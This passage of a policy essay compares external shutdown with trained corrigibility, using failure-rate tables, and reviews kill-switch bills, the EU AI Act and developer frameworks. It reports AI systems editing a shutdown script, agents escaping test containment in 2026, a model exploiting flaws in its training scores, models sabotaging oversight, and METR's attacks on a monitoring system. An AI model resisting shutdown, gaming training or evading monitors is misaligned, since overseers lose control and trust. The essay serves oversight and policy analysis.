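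| What the operator needs | External stop | Corrigible disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a running process | Yes, on machines and accounts the operator controls | Yes, if the request arrives and the agent understands it |
| Learn about unfinished work elsewhere | No | Yes, if the agent's report is accurate |
| Keep the agent from weakening the stop beforehand | Only by denying it the means | Yes |
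| Correct the agent without halting it | No | Yes |
| Control a model whose aims are unknown | Yes, unless the agent can get around the stop | No, because the disposition is unknown too |

Dung and Mai call safeguards redundant when each is meant to be enough alone. By that standard, external shutdown and trained corrigibility are redundant only in the top row. In the other rows, the operator depends mainly on one of them, and the formula for joint failure does not apply.

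Suppose the coding agent fails to mention an outside account, such as its subscription to the testing service, 2% of the time, and its developer has no other way to find out. Replacing a shutdown switch that works 99% of the time with a perfect one would not change that 2%. Operators who count the switch and trained corrigibility as two layers may therefore overestimate how well they are protected against leftovers. Searching the logs and bills would add a second layer of protection against leftovers, since it doesn't rely on what the agent reports.

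The bottom row matters most to an operator who uses a model someone else trained. A business that downloads a model can test whether it stops on request, but tests may miss a backdoor. The business can still end the process on its own servers, so an operator should have a working external stop before giving an unfamiliar model any tools, even if the developer reports excellent compliance.

### Corrigibility as a condition of the stop

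One can also argue that an external stop needs corrigibility to keep working, so corrigibility isn't a second layer. In Carey and Everitt's chain, an external stop bypasses the agent's decision to obey, but it still depends on what the agent did before the request. On this view, an operator can assume the 1% failure rate only for an agent that leaves the stop alone.

To estimate how much the argument might matter, suppose an operator runs many agents, and 99% of them don't interfere with the external stop. The stop fails on these agents 0.5% of the time, and they ignore 2% of shutdown requests. The other 1% try to defeat the stop, succeed half the time, and never comply with shutdown requests.

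| | Share of agents | Stop fails | Agent does not comply | Both fail (share of all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the stop alone | 99% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Work against the stop | 1% | 50% | 100% | 0.50% |

The stop still fails about 1% of the time overall, but nearly all the joint failures come from the 1% of agents that work against it. Halving the ordinary failures would barely change the joint failure rate of 0.51%. The rate would fall to about 0.26% if training halved the number of agents that work against the stop, or if better security halved their success. In this example, training an agent not to interfere and making interference harder both protect the same switch.

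The argument that external shutdown depends on corrigibility is much weaker when an agent cannot interfere with the shutdown mechanism. If Palisade's models had been unable to edit the shutdown script, their willingness to be shut down would hardly have mattered. The same is true of most agents that stay within managed infrastructure. Shutdown depends on corrigibility for agents that can open accounts, create credentials or start programs elsewhere.

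Corrigibility also depends partly on external infrastructure. Perez discusses a proposal by Benavoli and colleagues for an agent that ranks a shutdown command above every other goal. Benavoli and colleagues proved that no ordinary score can express an absolute ban on evading shutdown, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Instead, the agent must compare options on shutdown first, and on the task only to break ties. Even then, the design works only if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state. If the coding agent obeyed a stop request halfway through moving a database, half the database would be in each place, and ordinary software would have to complete or reverse the move.

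Corrigibility is a backup when external shutdown fails for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a network outage or a responder who ends the wrong program. It can also keep the agent from interfering with shutdown, but it is not a backup if the agent does interfere.

### Whether relying on one leads to neglect of the other

People may also weaken one safeguard because they trust the other. The evidence for this is indirect. Perez reviews research finding that people lose vigilance when they oversee automated systems that rarely require intervention. In experiments where models tried to sabotage human oversight, the models succeeded as much because the evaluators had become trusting and inattentive as because the models were skillful. If an agent nearly always stops when asked, its operators have little reason to practice ending its program, and they may not learn until an emergency that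 the person with the right login has left the company.

Trust in outside controls can also lead people to weaken a model's own safeguards. In the cyber tests that went wrong in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran models without some of their usual safeguards, in environments that were supposed to limit the damage. They had a good reason, since nobody can measure a dangerous ability in a model that refuses to show it. But when the outside controls failed, fewer safeguards remained to restrain the agents. The missing safeguards were mostly filters and refusals, so these tests are only a partial analogy for corrigibility.

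Operators who also rely on an agent's training may neglect the external stop. Suppose the stop fails 1% of the time and the training fails 2% of the time. If these failures are independent, the stop's failure rate would have to rise to 50% before the pair did worse than a well-maintained stop alone, and ordinary carelessness wouldn't raise it that far. But if agents cause 90% of the stop's failures, training removes only a tenth of the stop's failures, and neglect that let agents defeat the stop in one more case per thousand would cancel the whole benefit. Neglect is therefore a minor worry for simple agents and a serious one for agents that might resist.

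Operators can limit the neglect by testing each safeguard separately. Staff could periodically end an agent's program without asking it to stop, and on another day ask it to stop without using the switch. Neither drill shows what happens when an agent tries to prevent its shutdown, so operators would need to test that separately with an agent instructed to try.

Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. They write that it isn't yet clear whether current training will produce agents that resist shutdown, and that developers would benefit from being able to switch to a method that makes resistance less likely. Their example is training agents to be neutral about how long they run, as Cullen and colleagues do. Developers could then put off this training until it is needed, which should appeal to Thorstad. The plan works only if someone has already made the method practical for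 large models, and the published tests so far involve small ones.

### What laws require

The most direct proposal in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the House bill written in response to the July break-in. It would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not cover the developer of the coding agent, but it probably would cover the company that supplies the model.

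A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would check this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data, so the company could not rely only on the agent's report that it had stopped.

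The bill contains no duty to train a model to accept shutdown. A model's behavior matters only through the list of incidents, which includes

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursuit by the system of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a shutdown mechanism or obtaining its own weights without permission.

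These incidents are close to violations of the 2015 conditions for corrigibility. A company would have to report them within 15 days but would not have to prevent them. It would still have an incentive to do so, because an incident could lead to a government shutdown order, and defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. The reporting requirement is awkward for concealment, because a company learns that an AI has concealed something only when the concealment fails.

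The bill's list covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The sponsor's announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), still presents the bill as an answer to that break-in. The text could be read as either covering the break-in or excluding it. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could settle this by adding a sentence about tests that affect outside systems.

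Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. On November 26 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ended. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch. If the bill doesn't pass by early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

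A second House bill, the Frontier Act, is broader. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government would also license independent organizations to assess companies' practices. These assessors could in principle examine how a model responds to shutdown, which a rule about switches alone would not prompt anyone to do.

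The European Union's AI Act also focuses on external shutdown. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state. An explanatory passage adds that the system should have built-in limits that the system itself cannot override. This is the closest the Act comes to calling for a stop that doesn't depend on the system's cooperation.

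A voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models covers the models' dispositions. Perez notes that the code treats losing the ability to shut down a model as a systemic risk, and lists deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible sources of that risk. Companies that sign the code agree to restrict or withdraw a model if the risk is unacceptable, but they decide for themselves whether it is.

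Perez surveyed forty instruments. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, and none of the forty provides for halting an agent at several places at once. He lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips in those servers, and the power supply. No instrument in force covers the program's server, the chips or the power supply. Perez was looking for stop provisions, so his count doesn't show how many instruments address a model's disposition.

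California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, address this indirectly, though neither gives anyone the power to stop a model. They require developers to report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk.

Perez's incident data support requiring a capacity to stop. In 35 incidents involving agentic systems, a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of them the missing element was technical. Most of those 30 incidents involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the data are weak evidence about systems like the coding agent.

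### What developers' policies provide

Developers try to train models to be corrigible, but their published risk frameworks deal mainly with when to hold back a model. Perez finds that Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay development and deployment in two of the three situations it considers, which differ in how competitors behave. Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding deployment, and OpenAI's provides for halting development if a model reaches its Critical capability level, until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. None of the three covers stopping a model that is already running.

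Microsoft's more general standard from 2022 goes a little further, requiring developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long each step would take to reach every user. Perez points out that the standard assumes developers already have these abilities and does not require anyone to build them.

Against a misaligned model, OpenAI's framework relies on containment through restricted permissions and closed-off software environments. It doesn't rely on the model's disposition, which is sensible because it assumes that disposition is bad. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on containment, which failed in July. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model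 into isolated test environments, while development continued.

Anthropic has also used outside control to repair a model's disposition. In August it disclosed that in February it had rolled back part of Claude Mythos Preview's training after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how the training scored it. The rollback worked because Anthropic controlled the training computers and still had an earlier version of the model, and it didn't need the model's agreement.

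According to Axios, OpenAI is working toward automatic shutdown, while Anthropic focuses more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. Researchers at METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about, some of which it has since fixed. These vulnerabilities probably would not have shown up in a record of ordinary failures or in a test where the agent was trying to cooperate.
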